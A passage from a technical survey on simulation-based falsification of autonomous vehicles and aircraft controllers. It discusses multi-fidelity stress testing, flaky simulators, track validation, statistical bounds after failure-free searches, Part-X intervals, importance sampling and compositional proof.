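Both runs are still counterexamples in the simulator, whichever probability model is used. An engineer can also recalculate their likelihoods under several plausible models without rerunning the simulation. But a search guided by a wrong model may have missed the failure that the right model would rank as most likely.

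### From a cheap simulator to an accurate one

A simulator can be wrong because it leaves things out, and engineers often accept this to save time. Accurate simulators are slow because they model the sensors and the vehicle's physics in detail and run the complete driving software. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) took ten hours to run 4,060 steps of NVIDIA's DriveSim, about 9 seconds per step. At that speed, the roughly 45,000 steps a search needed in their simpler tests would take more than four days.

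Their solution is to find a failure in a cheap simulator and use it as a guide in the accurate one. They adapted the backward algorithm, which trains a neural network from a single recorded example:

1. Run adaptive stress testing in the cheap simulator until it finds a failure.
2. Convert the recorded disturbances into a run of the accurate simulator.
3. Start the accurate simulator ten steps before the end of that run, and train a network to cause a failure from there.
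4. When a batch of training runs includes a failure, move the starting point four steps earlier and train again.
5. Continue back to the beginning of the run.

Small disturbances are often enough to cause a collision when one is already close, so the network learns the last steps easily. Each earlier start adds only a few steps to learn. The network can depart from the recording, which helps when the accurate simulator has a similar but not identical failure. If training from one point finds no failure within its training budget, the algorithm still moves the start back. After five such moves in a row, it rejects the recording as an error of the less accurate simulator.

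Koren and colleagues tested this on a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk, with four differences between the fast simulator and the accurate one. The table gives the number of simulator steps needed to find a failure.

| What the cheap simulator simplified | Cheap steps | Accurate steps, direct search | Accurate steps, backward algorithm | Accurate steps, reusing the cheap simulator's network |
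|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| All values rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| No filter on noisy measurements | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| No laser-based perception system | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 | Not possible |

The algorithm saved between 56% and 95% of the accurate steps. In the cases where it could reuse the network, it saved up to 94%. The failures it found also scored as more likely than those from the direct search. But with the filter removed, the algorithm ran 112,000 less accurate steps to save 26,200 accurate ones, which reduces total computation only if a less accurate step takes under about a quarter of the computation of an accurate one. The algorithm also sometimes found no failure with a reused network in cases where it found one with a fresh network.

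In three of the four cases, the "accurate" simulator was itself simple, and the less accurate one was a degraded copy of it. Every recorded failure led to a failure in the accurate simulator, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the algorithm rejects false ones. Koren and colleagues hoped that most failures in an accurate simulator would also appear in a less accurate one. They warned that if some have no close counterpart there, starting from the less accurate simulator's failures could make them harder to find.

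### How often simulators agree

Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, ran 592 driving scenarios in pairs of simulators, one detailed and one simple, and found that the simple simulators missed most of the failures. For the driving software Autoware Mini, they compared CARLA with a simple simulator that gives the software the true positions of everything around it. For the planner FrenetiX, they compared BeamNG.tech with CommonRoad, a lightweight two-dimensional simulator.

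The simulators had the same pass-or-fail result on 78.5% of the Autoware scenarios and 62.3% of the FrenetiX ones. Nearly all of these matches were safe runs. Only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both simulators, and when the results differed, the failure usually occurred only in the detailed simulator. In full searches with equal time, searching only in the simpler simulators led to an average of 7.6 failures that were confirmed in the detailed ones, while searching in the detailed ones found 73.7. In a scenario where a slower car cuts in, searching in the simpler simulator led to no confirmed failures.

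The tool, SimFusion, trains a classifier to predict from a scenario's settings whether the two simulators will agree. If the predicted chance of agreement is above 80%, it uses the less detailed simulator, and otherwise the detailed one. SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer runs of the detailed simulator. For Autoware, collecting the training data took another 7.4 hours, while each search lasted three hours or less.

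A control experiment by Sorokin and colleagues suggests that the classifier contributed only a small part of the gains they credit to it. Compared with a version that chose the simulator at random, SimFusion did only 17% better on Autoware and 22% better on FrenetiX. By those figures, random choice would still have found roughly twice as many failures as the detailed simulator alone. The researchers also took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the less detailed simulator and reran them in the detailed one, where 20% failed in a pedestrian-braking scenario and 16% failed with FrenetiX.

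Detailed simulators also disagree with one another. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) describes running the same search in two industrial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. Of the three scores that guided the search, one was consistent between the simulators, one was largely consistent, and one was not. The paper suggests that a score varies more when it depends on components, such as sensors, that the simulators model differently.

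*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test in several simulators and giving priority to results on which they agree. Agreement makes it less likely that a result comes from an error in one simulator, though the simulators may share the same simplification. However, an ensemble can discard a real failure that only one simulator can represent. For example, if only one of two simulators drew shadows, an ensemble would have given low priority to TaxiNet's failures in the afternoon.

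### The same test, a different result

Falsification tools usually assume that the same disturbances always produce the same run, so that anyone can replay a counterexample. Many driving simulators violate this assumption. Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each with the same driving program. In 40 of them, the number of safety violations changed between repeats. In one scenario, where the car met another car at a four-way stop, it passed safely in some repeats, got stuck in others, and collided in others. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that tiny differences in position grew into different outcomes.

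Osikowicz and colleagues also ran 200 scenarios in MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, and none of them varied between runs. They list likely causes of the variation in CARLA: tasks that run in a varying order, rounding in arithmetic, reliance on the computer's clock, and a game engine that may be built for speed over repeatability. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) adds image processing and communication delays between programs.

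Estimates of how often simulated tests give inconsistent verdicts vary greatly. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports inconsistent verdicts in 1% to 5% of tests, which the study discarded. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) found rates from 1% to 74% across five combinations of simulator and driving software. Tests of lane keeping alone varied least. The driving software can also be the cause. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports that many of the failures found in a search of Baidu's Apollo could not be fully reproduced, mainly because Apollo itself doesn't behave identically each time.

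If the same test can give different results, a search that runs each test once will keep tests that only happened to go badly. Amini and colleagues show a CARLA run in which the car left the road for no apparent reason and crashed into a building, though another run of the same test was normal. A search that ran this test once and got the crash would record it as its best result.

The remedy is to repeat each failing test and report how often it fails. A test that fails 30% of the time will pass a single replay 70% of the time, but it will pass ten in a row less than 3% of the time. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running a sample of at least 30 scenarios at least ten times each before the main experiment. At five minutes per run, the minimum of 300 runs takes about 25 hours.

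### Failures on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) provide the most direct evidence in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, where they took tests from a simulator to a real car. They built a detailed simulated copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test facility in California. In their scenario, a car running Apollo turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway, and continues. The search varied when the pedestrian set off, the distance walked before stopping, and the length of the stop. The centre of the car had to stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian.

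About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests violated the requirement. The program drew the three values evenly from ranges that Fremont and colleagues had chosen, so this rate doesn't estimate how often such failures happen on the road. For the track, they selected two failing tests, three that passed but lay close to failures, and two that passed comfortably. There, a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road in front of a Lincoln MKZ.

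| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Passed, but close to failures | 3 | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Passed comfortably | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Of the 15 track runs of tests that had passed in simulation, 14 (93.3%) were safe. Five track runs of tests that had failed in simulation were unsafe, and one of these ended in a collision. The car braked, then repeatedly crept forward while the dummy was standing still, and hit it.

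The numbers are small, but they show that the simulator's results were informative. If those results had been unrelated to what happened on the track, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, counting every run as independent. The 62.5% rate is much less certain, because with eight runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. The tests also weren't a random sample of the simulated failures, because the track equipment couldn't easily reproduce failures in which the pedestrian set off late.

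The failures came from different parts of Apollo. Fremont and colleagues replayed the data from the six unsafe runs and attributed four to Apollo's planner, which kept switching between giving way and going first. In the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In the remaining run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

Individual runs on the track often differed a lot from the simulation. In one test the simulated car never came closer than 5.85 m, but in one of three track runs the real car came within 1.94 m. In another test, the minimum distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m over five track runs. Some of this variation came from the equipment, since a person had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

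To separate these causes, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs five times each, using the timings that had occurred on the track. They measured the largest gap between two paths on a scale that combines metres and seconds. The gap averaged 5 to 11 between track and simulation, and 1 to 4 between repeated simulations. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't model a slight uphill slope precisely. They concluded that the simulator was good enough to choose track tests, but not to support guarantees about the real car. They also suggest that a test whose result varies widely may reveal a car that is too sensitive to small changes, so the variation itself would be worth investigating.

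### Real cars among simulated ones

Track tests are slow. At GoMentum, eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs. Mixed testing is a compromise in which a real car drives on a track and receives the positions of simulated vehicles. *VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform of this kind at Tongji University in Shanghai. It has 14 automated cars, remote-controlled vehicles with foam bodies for dangerous manoeuvres, and simulated traffic that reacts to the real cars.

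In one test, three real and three simulated cars crossed a junction using a cooperative driving method that had performed well in simulation. All six got through, but one real car made an emergency stop in the middle of the junction because another real car had slowed down more gently than its simulated version. The simulation had missed this interaction failure because its cars braked differently from real ones.

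The platform can also make the surrounding cars drive more aggressively when the tested car performs well. The share of moments in which a collision was less than 2.5 seconds away rose from 2.64% to 5.80%. In one case, a car accelerated while the tested car was merging, and the two sideswiped each other. Cui and colleagues describe no penalty for implausible driving, so these failures raise the same questions as those from a pure simulation about who was at fault and how likely the events are.

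Mixed testing can also make a system look safer than it is. In one test, a safety driver took control of a car turning left at a junction and slowed to let an oncoming car pass. When the platform simulated the same situation without the intervention, the automated car turned first and the oncoming car slowed to let it through. Cui and colleagues take this as evidence that the intervention was unnecessary, but that conclusion depends on how willing the simulated driver was to give way, and the real driver might have kept going.

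To check the platform, they recorded five kinds of driving, such as lane changes and roundabouts, once with only real vehicles and once on the mixed platform. Movements in the two sets of recordings had correlations of 0.985 to 0.993. But they first stretched and compressed time to match the recordings as closely as possible, which can hide a car that brakes half a second late. At 10 m/s, that delay means 5 m of extra travel. They also compared movements rather than failures, so the check doesn't show how often a collision on the platform would also happen with only real vehicles.

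## What can be concluded when a search finds nothing?

If the runs were independent random draws, a search without failures puts an upper limit on the share of inputs that fail. If an optimiser chose the runs, there is usually no such limit. Either way, the result covers only the disturbances that the search could vary.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose a share *p* of all permitted inputs violates the requirement, and engineers draw *n* inputs independently at random. Each run passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, set this probability to 0.05 and take logarithms:

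*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. The upper bound on the share of runs that fail is therefore about 3% after 100 runs without a failure, and about 0.1% after 3,000.

The 95% describes the method, not the particular system being tested. Of 1,000 designs that each fail on 3% of inputs, about 48 would pass a hundred random runs. Repeated testing makes a false pass more likely. If a team tests such a design in twenty rounds of a hundred new runs each, with ineffective repairs between rounds, it has about a 62% chance of at least one clean round. A team that reports only the clean round has not shown that the design fails on less than 3% of inputs.

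The bound also applies only to the distribution the engineers sampled from. If they sampled uniformly from the permitted ranges, it limits the falsifying volume, which is the share of the input space that violates the requirement. If they sampled from the disturbance model, it limits the probability of failure per run.

### Why the bound fails for guided searches

In the drone corridor example, a search that always moved towards lower robustness got stuck beside the left-hand wall and never found the collision on the right, which 5% of the permitted crosswinds cause. After 1,000 such runs without a collision, the 3/*n* bound would wrongly put the share of crosswinds that cause a collision below 0.3%. A hundred random runs would have less than a 1% chance of missing the collision.

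The derivation multiplied the same probability, 1 − *p*, once for each run. That doesn't work for a guided search, because each input depends on the results of earlier ones and most inputs come from a small part of the space. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, attribute this problem to the uneven sampling that lets guided searches find failures quickly.

A guided search that finds no failures can still be good evidence if robustness decreases steadily towards every failure, but engineers seldom know that it does. They can safely apply the bound to any runs drawn at random before the guidance began. The Bayesian optimiser in Ψ-TaLiRo, for example, starts with 100 sampled points. If those are independent draws and all pass, they support a bound of 3%, and the 1,400 guided runs that follow don't tighten it.

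### Fifteen thousand clean runs that missed a failure

Even a valid bound may mean little, as requirement CC4, on the gaps in a line of five cars, shows. In the 2026 competition, random sampling found no violation of CC4 in ten trials of 1,500 runs each. Khandait and colleagues don't calculate a bound from this, but it would be 3/15,000, meaning that fewer than about one input in 5,000 violates CC4.

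However, the reinforcement learning tool CRLFal found a violation in eight of ten trials, and the organisers' checker confirmed all eight. The successful trials averaged 43.6 runs and the other two used their full 100, for a total of about 550. If one input in 5,000 fails, 550 random runs would produce about 0.1 failures on average.

These results are consistent, because the bound never ruled out failures. The input format can make the failing share this small. In the fixed format, the first car's throttle and brake are each set by 20 values, so every input is a point in a 40-dimensional box. If a violation required only that 13 of those values each fall in a particular half of their range, and the rest didn't matter, the failing share would be one in 8,192. Fifteen thousand random runs would then find no violation about 16% of the time.

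When a search finds no violation, that result also applies only to the requirement as worded. *ARCH-COMP 2022 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2022) lists a requirement, CC4, that the gap stay wide for 20 seconds at a stretch. The 2026 version requires 5 seconds, so an input that violated the old CC4 may satisfy the new one.

### Part-X: a guided search that reports a volume

Part-X is an attempt to get a statement about the failing share out of a guided search. It works as follows:

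1. Treat the whole permitted input space as one box and simulate some points spread across it.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results. This is a statistical model of the kind that Bayesian optimisation uses.
3. Simulate more points where the model suggests that robustness may be lowest, and refit the model.
4. If even the pessimistic predictions are above zero everywhere in the box, label it satisfying. If even the optimistic ones are below zero, label it violating.
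5. Otherwise, cut the box in two along a randomly chosen dimension and repeat the process for each half.

Part-X still runs some simulations in labelled boxes, with more in those where the model predicts a higher chance of failure, and it removes a label if new results contradict it. Each box has its own model, so a sudden jump in robustness in one place causes less error in predictions elsewhere. When the budget runs out, Part-X estimates the falsifying volume as the share of the space where its models predict negative robustness. It can also make this estimate from another tool's runs, without new simulations.

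On three two-dimensional mathematical functions, the model-based estimates were within 4% of those from a large random sample. Pedrielli and colleagues then tested Part-X on the F-16 ground-collision problem, varying the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw. They raised the starting altitude to make failures harder to find. Part-X used 50 trials of up to 5,000 runs at each altitude, and random sampling used 250,000 runs in total.

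| Starting altitude | Part-X trials with a failure | Random trials with a failure | Part-X interval for the falsifying volume, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 ft | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 671 to 702 |
| 2,338 ft | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 0 to 12 |
| 2,338.4 ft | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 to 9.3 |
| 2,338.5 ft | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 to 8.8 |
| 2,350 ft | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 to 0.048 |

At 2,338.4 feet, Part-X found failures that 250,000 random runs missed. The random runs support an upper limit on the failure rate of 12 per million, which is consistent with failures being rare. At 2,350 feet, the upper end of Part-X's interval is 250 times lower than that limit, with no more runs. The extra precision comes from the Gaussian processes and depends on how well they fit. Pedrielli and colleagues call the 2,350-foot result inconclusive because the interval includes zero, and leave it to the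 engineer to decide whether the remaining volume is tolerable.

The published interval matches the average estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations across the 50 trials, cut off at zero, so it measures how much the estimate varies between trials. An error that all the trials share, such as a model that smooths over a narrow dip in robustness, doesn't widen the interval.

Pedrielli and colleagues also prove limits on the volume that Part-X mislabels, but under assumptions that are hard to check. The proof assumes that the parameters of each Gaussian process are known, but in practice the program estimates them from the same runs. It also relies on a theorem from learning theory about random samples, whereas Part-X chooses many of its points deliberately, which also invalidates the 3/*n* bound. Even if the theorem applies, it is weak for small samples. With 40 runs in a box and 95% confidence,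 it allows more than a quarter of the box to be mislabeled.

### Testing the intervals on the 2026 results

Part-X was the only tool in the 2026 competition to report such intervals, and Khandait and colleagues decline to analyse them in depth. Their results for random sampling provide a check. On requirement AT52, the second-gear version of AT51, random sampling found a failure in all ten trials, after 74.1 runs on average. Ten failures in about 741 runs is a rate of 1.3%. The next table does the same calculation for other requirements, all in the fixed input format.

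| Requirement | Random sampling: failures and total runs | Failing share this implies | Part-X trials with a failure | Part-X interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT52 | 10 in 741 | 1.3% | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 |
| CCx | 6 in 8,380 | 0.07% | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 |
| AT51 | 10 in 205 | 4.9% | 10 of 10 | 22% to 59% |
| AT6a | 10 in 1,566 | 0.6% | 10 of 10 | 5.8% to 19% |
| AT54 | 10 in 479 | 2.1% | 10 of 10 | 0 to 7.7% |
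| AT1 | 0 in 15,000 | below 0.02% | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0.06% |
| CC4 | 0 in 15,000 | below 0.02% | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 |

For AT52, Part-X found a failure in every trial but reported a falsifying volume of exactly zero. Rounding can't explain the zero, because the report gives other limits as small as 0.0027%. Chance can't explain it either, since ten failures in 741 runs are compatible with a share between about 0.6% and 2.3%. The same conflict appears for CCx. For AT51 and AT6a, the error goes the other way, with the lower end of the interval several times the share that random sampling implies.

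A mismatch in input formats could explain part of the disagreement. The fixed format is meant to make results comparable, and Ernst and colleagues describe it as precisely fixing the signal. But Khandait and colleagues don't list the control points that the random baseline used. If those points differed from Part-X's, the two methods sampled different spaces. That would weaken the comparison for AT51 and AT6a, but it would not justify the zero for AT52, because Part-X's own runs included failures.

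The more likely explanation is that the space is too large for the budget. Part-X had 2,000 runs per trial and spent at least 20 new ones on each unlabelled box, so it could examine at most about 100 boxes. Halving each of CC4's 40 dimensions once would produce about a trillion boxes. A model fitted to a few dozen runs in a 40-dimensional box can easily have no negative region.

CC4 is therefore the worrying case. Part-X found no failures and reported an interval of 0 to 0, which looks like a guarantee of safety, but other tools had found confirmed counterexamples. Part-X gave the same interval for AT52, where it had found failures itself, so the interval doesn't show whether the search found any.

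On the F-16 benchmark in 2026, Part-X found no failure in ten trials and again reported 0 to 0, while four other methods each reported failures in all ten of their trials. The benchmark has only three inputs, so the size of the search space does not explain the difference. One possible cause is the range of starting angles. In 2021, Pedrielli and colleagues printed the same ranges that Ernst and colleagues later identified as a misprint in a 2019 competition report. If Part-X still searches those ranges, its result applies to a different set of flights.

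### A volume is not a probability

The falsifying volume counts every permitted input equally, so even a correct value isn't the probability that the system fails in use. The drone hits a wall if three standard normal gusts add up to 3 or more, which happens on about 4% of flights. If the search may choose each gust between −3 and 3, the falsifying volume is 17%. Widening the range to between −6 and 6 raises the volume to 32% without changing the drone or the weather.

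The error can also understate the risk. Suppose a different drone becomes unstable only in nearly calm air, when all three gusts are within 0.5 of zero. That region is about 0.5% of the space in which each gust lies between −3 and 3, but 5.6% of flights fall inside it. AT1, the speed limit, may be similar, because a driver joining a motorway might well use nearly full throttle for 20 seconds.

A third quantity is the probability that any failing input exists. Pedrielli and colleagues sometimes interpret the falsifying volume as this probability, but the two are very different for CC4. The probability is 1, because the competition's checker confirmed several failing inputs, while the volume is below 0.0002.

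### The most likely path can misrepresent the risk

Adaptive stress testing uses the disturbance model, so it avoids the problem with volume. But it returns a single path, and the risk depends on every path that leads to failure.

Suppose a system has one failing path with a probability of 0.001 and 10,000 others with a probability of 0.000001 each. The others add up to 0.01, so the total risk is 0.011. The search would correctly return the first path, but repairing only that path would remove just 9% of the risk. The next search would return a path that is a thousand times less likely, which would look like a much larger improvement.

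Stress testing can rank two designs in the wrong order. If design A has a single failing path with a probability of 0.002, and design B has 10,000 unlikely failing paths with a total probability of 0.01, stress testing would rank A as far more dangerous even though B fails five times as often.

A stress test that finds no failure doesn't establish the probability of the most likely failing path. Even if engineers knew that probability, they could use it to put an upper limit on the total probability of failure only if they also knew how many failing paths there are.

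### Estimating the probability of failure

The direct way to estimate the total risk is to draw runs from the disturbance model and count failures. Measuring a failure rate *p* to within about 10% takes roughly 100/*p* runs, or 100 million if one run in a million fails.

Importance sampling reduces the number of simulation runs needed. Engineers replace the disturbance model's distribution, *p*, with a distribution *q* that produces failures more often, and count each failing run *x* as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) failures instead of one. The average over all runs is then an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, as long as *q* can produce every failing run that *p* can.

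For example, suppose each simulated flight has one gust, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the drone hits a wall if the gust reaches 4. This happens in about 32 flights per million. Estimating this rate to within 10% by plain sampling takes about 3 million runs. If the program instead draws gusts from a normal distribution centred on 4, half the runs fail, and a failure at a gust of exactly 4 counts as about 1/3,000 of a failure. About 450 runs then give the same precision.

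The estimate can miss a failure that *q* almost never produces. Suppose the drone also hits the opposite wall if the gust is −3.5 or lower, which happens in about 233 flights per million. A distribution centred on 4 will practically never produce such a gust. The estimate would settle near 32 per million, although the true rate is about 264, and the runs would agree closely with one another. Engineers often choose *q* by looking at failures that a search has already found, so the estimate misses whatever the search missed. Mixing in some runs from the original disturbance model helps, but 1,000 such runs would have only about a one-in-five chance of including this second failure.

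A good *q* is hard to write by hand for automated driving, which involves many road users and long stretches in which nothing happens. In a 2023 study in *Nature*, Feng and colleagues trained one with dense reinforcement learning, which learns only from critical moments because they would otherwise be lost among the uneventful ones. The simulated traffic drives much as people do, but at certain moments the trained program raises the probability that a nearby vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre. Feng and colleagues report that this makes evaluating a vehicle 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The method estimates an accident rate instead of producing a list of crashes, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the model of human drivers represents rare behaviour.

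### Sampling the whole range of failures

Newer methods try to reproduce the entire distribution of failures, so that an engineer sees the common kinds of failure in proportion to how often they occur. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) presents DiFS, which trains a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. The network learns to turn random noise, step by step, into a sequence of disturbances that leads to failure. It takes a robustness value as input, which lets it learn from runs that only come close to failing. On a simple test problem, adding this input halved the number of training rounds. Across five problems with up to 1,200 dimensions, DiFS matched the true distribution of failures more accurately than the methods it was compared with.

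*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a similar test in traffic. The researchers drew over 1,000 failures per scenario from the trained network and compared them with failures from plain random simulation. The network's samples resembled the random-simulation failures more closely, scoring 0.89, than samples from the cross-entropy method, which scored 0.64. That older technique repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the worst runs so far. The network's coverage, a measure of how much of the range of true failures the samples reach, was 0.80. Some of the failures it missed involved rare, abnormal steering after a collision, which may not matter much.

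Other omissions matter more. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) covers a junction where errors in an automated car's observations lead to collisions. The researchers first trained one network for all four scenarios, but the training data were unbalanced, and the network missed collisions with vehicles arriving from some of the roads. They then trained a separate network for each scenario.

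They could notice the gap because they knew which roads vehicles could come from. Comparing a sampler with random simulation also works only if random simulation finds enough failures. When it finds none, as for CC4, there is no true distribution for comparison, so the sampler's results can't establish that nothing is missing.

### Measuring what a search has covered

Another approach is to measure how thoroughly the search explored, whether or not it found anything. Three kinds of measure are common.

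Discrepancy measures how unevenly the runs are spread. Take any box that starts at one fixed corner of the input space, and compare the share of runs inside it with its share of the volume. The discrepancy is the largest difference over all such boxes. In the corridor example, if 99% of the runs chose a wind between 0 and 0.5, which is 5% of the range, the discrepancy would be at least 0.94 out of 1. An engineer could see from this that the search had barely covered the rest of the range. A low discrepancy is harder to interpret, because a failing region can be small enough to fit between evenly spread runs.

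Combinatorial coverage divides each condition into a few levels and counts how many combinations of levels the runs have included. With nine conditions at four levels each, there are 262,144 complete combinations but only 576 pairs of levels, and a few dozen well-chosen runs can include every pair. Covering every pair would suit the failures of the taxiing aircraft on clear afternoons, which depended on the time of day and the cloud together. A test set that covers every pair can still miss a failure that needs three particular levels at once.

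Tree exploration tracks the states the system reaches instead of the inputs. The program picks a random target state, finds the visited state nearest to it, and extends the simulation from there towards the target. Engineers can divide the states into cells and report how many the tree has reached. But some cells may be physically impossible to reach, so reaching 60% of them could mean complete coverage or poor coverage. The method also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, which the compiled ACAS X software didn't allow.

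None of these measures gives a failure rate without further assumptions about where failures lie. Pedrielli and colleagues note that it is hard to draw conclusions from a search that finds no failures, even when the search is designed to maximise coverage. Low coverage is a more useful finding than high coverage, because it shows that the lack of observed failures is weak evidence that none exist.

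### Disturbances nobody gave the search

Every method so far works only inside the space that the engineers defined, but the total risk also includes failures under conditions that the simulator leaves out. Suppose a very large test shows that the system fails less than once per million hours under the simulated conditions, but some condition nobody modelled occurs once in 1,000 hours and causes a failure 1% of the time. That condition adds ten failures per million hours, ten times the bound on the tested part. Further runs can lower that bound, but they provide no evidence about the unmodelled condition. That evidence has to come from outside the search, such as from road data, incident reports, hazard analysis, or simulators that include details nobody specified.

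ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without any component breaking down. It distinguishes known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones, and manufacturers have to argue that the remaining risk from both is acceptably low. A counterexample moves a scenario from unknown to known. A search that finds nothing is at most one part of the argument about the remaining risk.

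The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles suggest a target of one death per ten million hours of operation. By the same reasoning as the 3/*n* bound, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death to support that figure at 95% confidence. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles running day and night would take more than three years to accumulate those hours. Simulation can do so much faster, but the rules require manufacturers that use it to show that their simulation tools are credible.

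Guided search is poorly suited to this kind of argument. Pedrielli and colleagues write that falsification's lack of guarantees after a finite number of runs prevents its use in certification procedures. Part-X, funded by a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, was meant to help provide such guarantees. Judging by the 2026 results, its intervals aren't yet reliable enough for certification.

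## Can search and compositional proof be combined?

Researchers have combined them in several ways. A search can test the assumptions that a proof depends on, or suggest contracts for a proof to use. It can also follow the structure of a compositional proof, dividing a large problem into parts and joining the results, which reduces the amount of simulation needed. But searching the parts separately can miss a failure that occurs only when they are combined, even if the result for each part is correct. A compositional proof rules out any such failure that would violate its requirement, as long as every component satisfies its contract and every assumption is true.

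### Searching for a broken assumption

The proof about the invented car depended on an unstated assumption, an unbroken view of the pedestrian. Suppose an engineer now writes it down: once the pedestrian comes into view, she stays visible for at least 0.5 s. The engineer can run a falsifier against the assumption itself:

1. Score each simulated traffic pattern by the length of the first glimpse minus 0.5 s.
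2. Search for a pattern with a negative score.
3. If one turns up, weaken the assumption and redo the proof, change a component, or exclude the situation from the theorem.
4. Search again with the new assumption.

This search is easier than the earlier search for a collision, which had to begin at random. The new score falls whenever the glimpse gets shorter, so an optimiser can minimise it directly.

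The car can avoid a collision even when the assumption fails. After one 0.4 s glimpse, it still stops 6.5 m short, so the engineer can use a weaker assumption. The car needs 22.5 m to brake, so it must start braking within 1.83 s, and perception must report within 1.63 s. The proof therefore needs only one unbroken half-second view that begins within 1.13 s of the first sighting. Two short glimpses in a row break this weaker assumption too.

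The engineer might then change perception so that it adds glimpses together. That handles glimpses of 0.4 s, but the search may also choose glimpses of 0.1 s with interruptions of 0.5 s. Perception then reports after 2.5 s, and the car hits the pedestrian at 11.4 m/s. No permitted pattern delays the report longer than that, so a proof can show that the car always stops in time if it drives more slowly, at 12.6 m/s or less. The new theorem has a narrower scope and explicitly assumes that no glimpse is shorter than 0.1 s and no interruption is longer than 0.5 s. The engineer can compare both limits with recordings of real traffic.

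This approach is limited because a search can't test an assumption until someone writes it down. Only a search for collisions, like the original one, can expose an assumption nobody has noticed.

For neural networks, researchers use perception contracts. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes one as a model that must cover the network's outputs, at least for some range of environments. Earlier researchers built perception contracts from data for camera-based lane keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane. The proof is rigorous, but the evidence that the network obeys the contract comes from recorded inputs and outputs, because the network is too complex for a proof.

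A falsifier could strengthen that evidence by searching for images on which the network breaks its contract. Each such image would show where to loosen the contract or narrow its range, as the runway crossing could have done for TaxiNet. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that contract-based methods also can't measure how safe the system is when the network doesn't meet its contract.

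### Mining requirements from simulations

Engineers often have no precise requirement to prove. Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Mining Requirements From Closed-Loop Control Models*, met requirements in the car industry as vague as "better fuel-efficiency", and old control software often came with none. Their method derives a requirement from the system's behaviour:

1. An engineer writes a template with blanks, such as "the speed stays below π for the first τ seconds".
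2. The program fills the blanks with the tightest values that fit every simulated run so far.
3. Breach tries to falsify the completed requirement.
4. If Breach finds a counterexample, the program adds that run to the others and returns to step 2. Otherwise, it returns the requirement.

The values that fill the blanks in a requirement have to be tight, because learning that a car never exceeds 500 mph is useless. If raising a value can only make the requirement easier to meet, or only harder, a binary search can fill the blanks quickly. With three blanks and 100 possible values for each, it takes about seven steps per blank, whereas trying every combination would take a million. Several sets of values may be equally tight. For a car accelerating at full throttle, a low speed limit over a short time and a high one over a long time can both fit exactly, so the engineer decides which blank to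 fill first.

Jin and colleagues applied the method to a gearbox, an engine's air-fuel controller, and an industrial prototype that controls the airflow in a diesel engine. It found a bug in the prototype that a designer confirmed. An engineer looking for unwanted oscillation can mine the requirement that a signal settles to some value within some time. Breach then looks for runs that settle later or not at all, and the engineer doesn't have to specify the size or frequency of the oscillation in advance.

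A proof could use a mined property as a component's guarantee or as an assumption about its surroundings, but the property is only a conjecture. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that Breach may miss a counterexample, but argue that a requirement that survives extensive simulation is probably close to the true one.

A limit that is only close to the true one may not be enough for a proof. In the gearbox benchmark, the vehicle can reach a speed of about 120.2 within 20 seconds, but random sampling never exceeded 120 in 15,000 runs. A mining loop with a search this weak would return a limit of 120 or less, and any proof that used that limit would start from a false premise.

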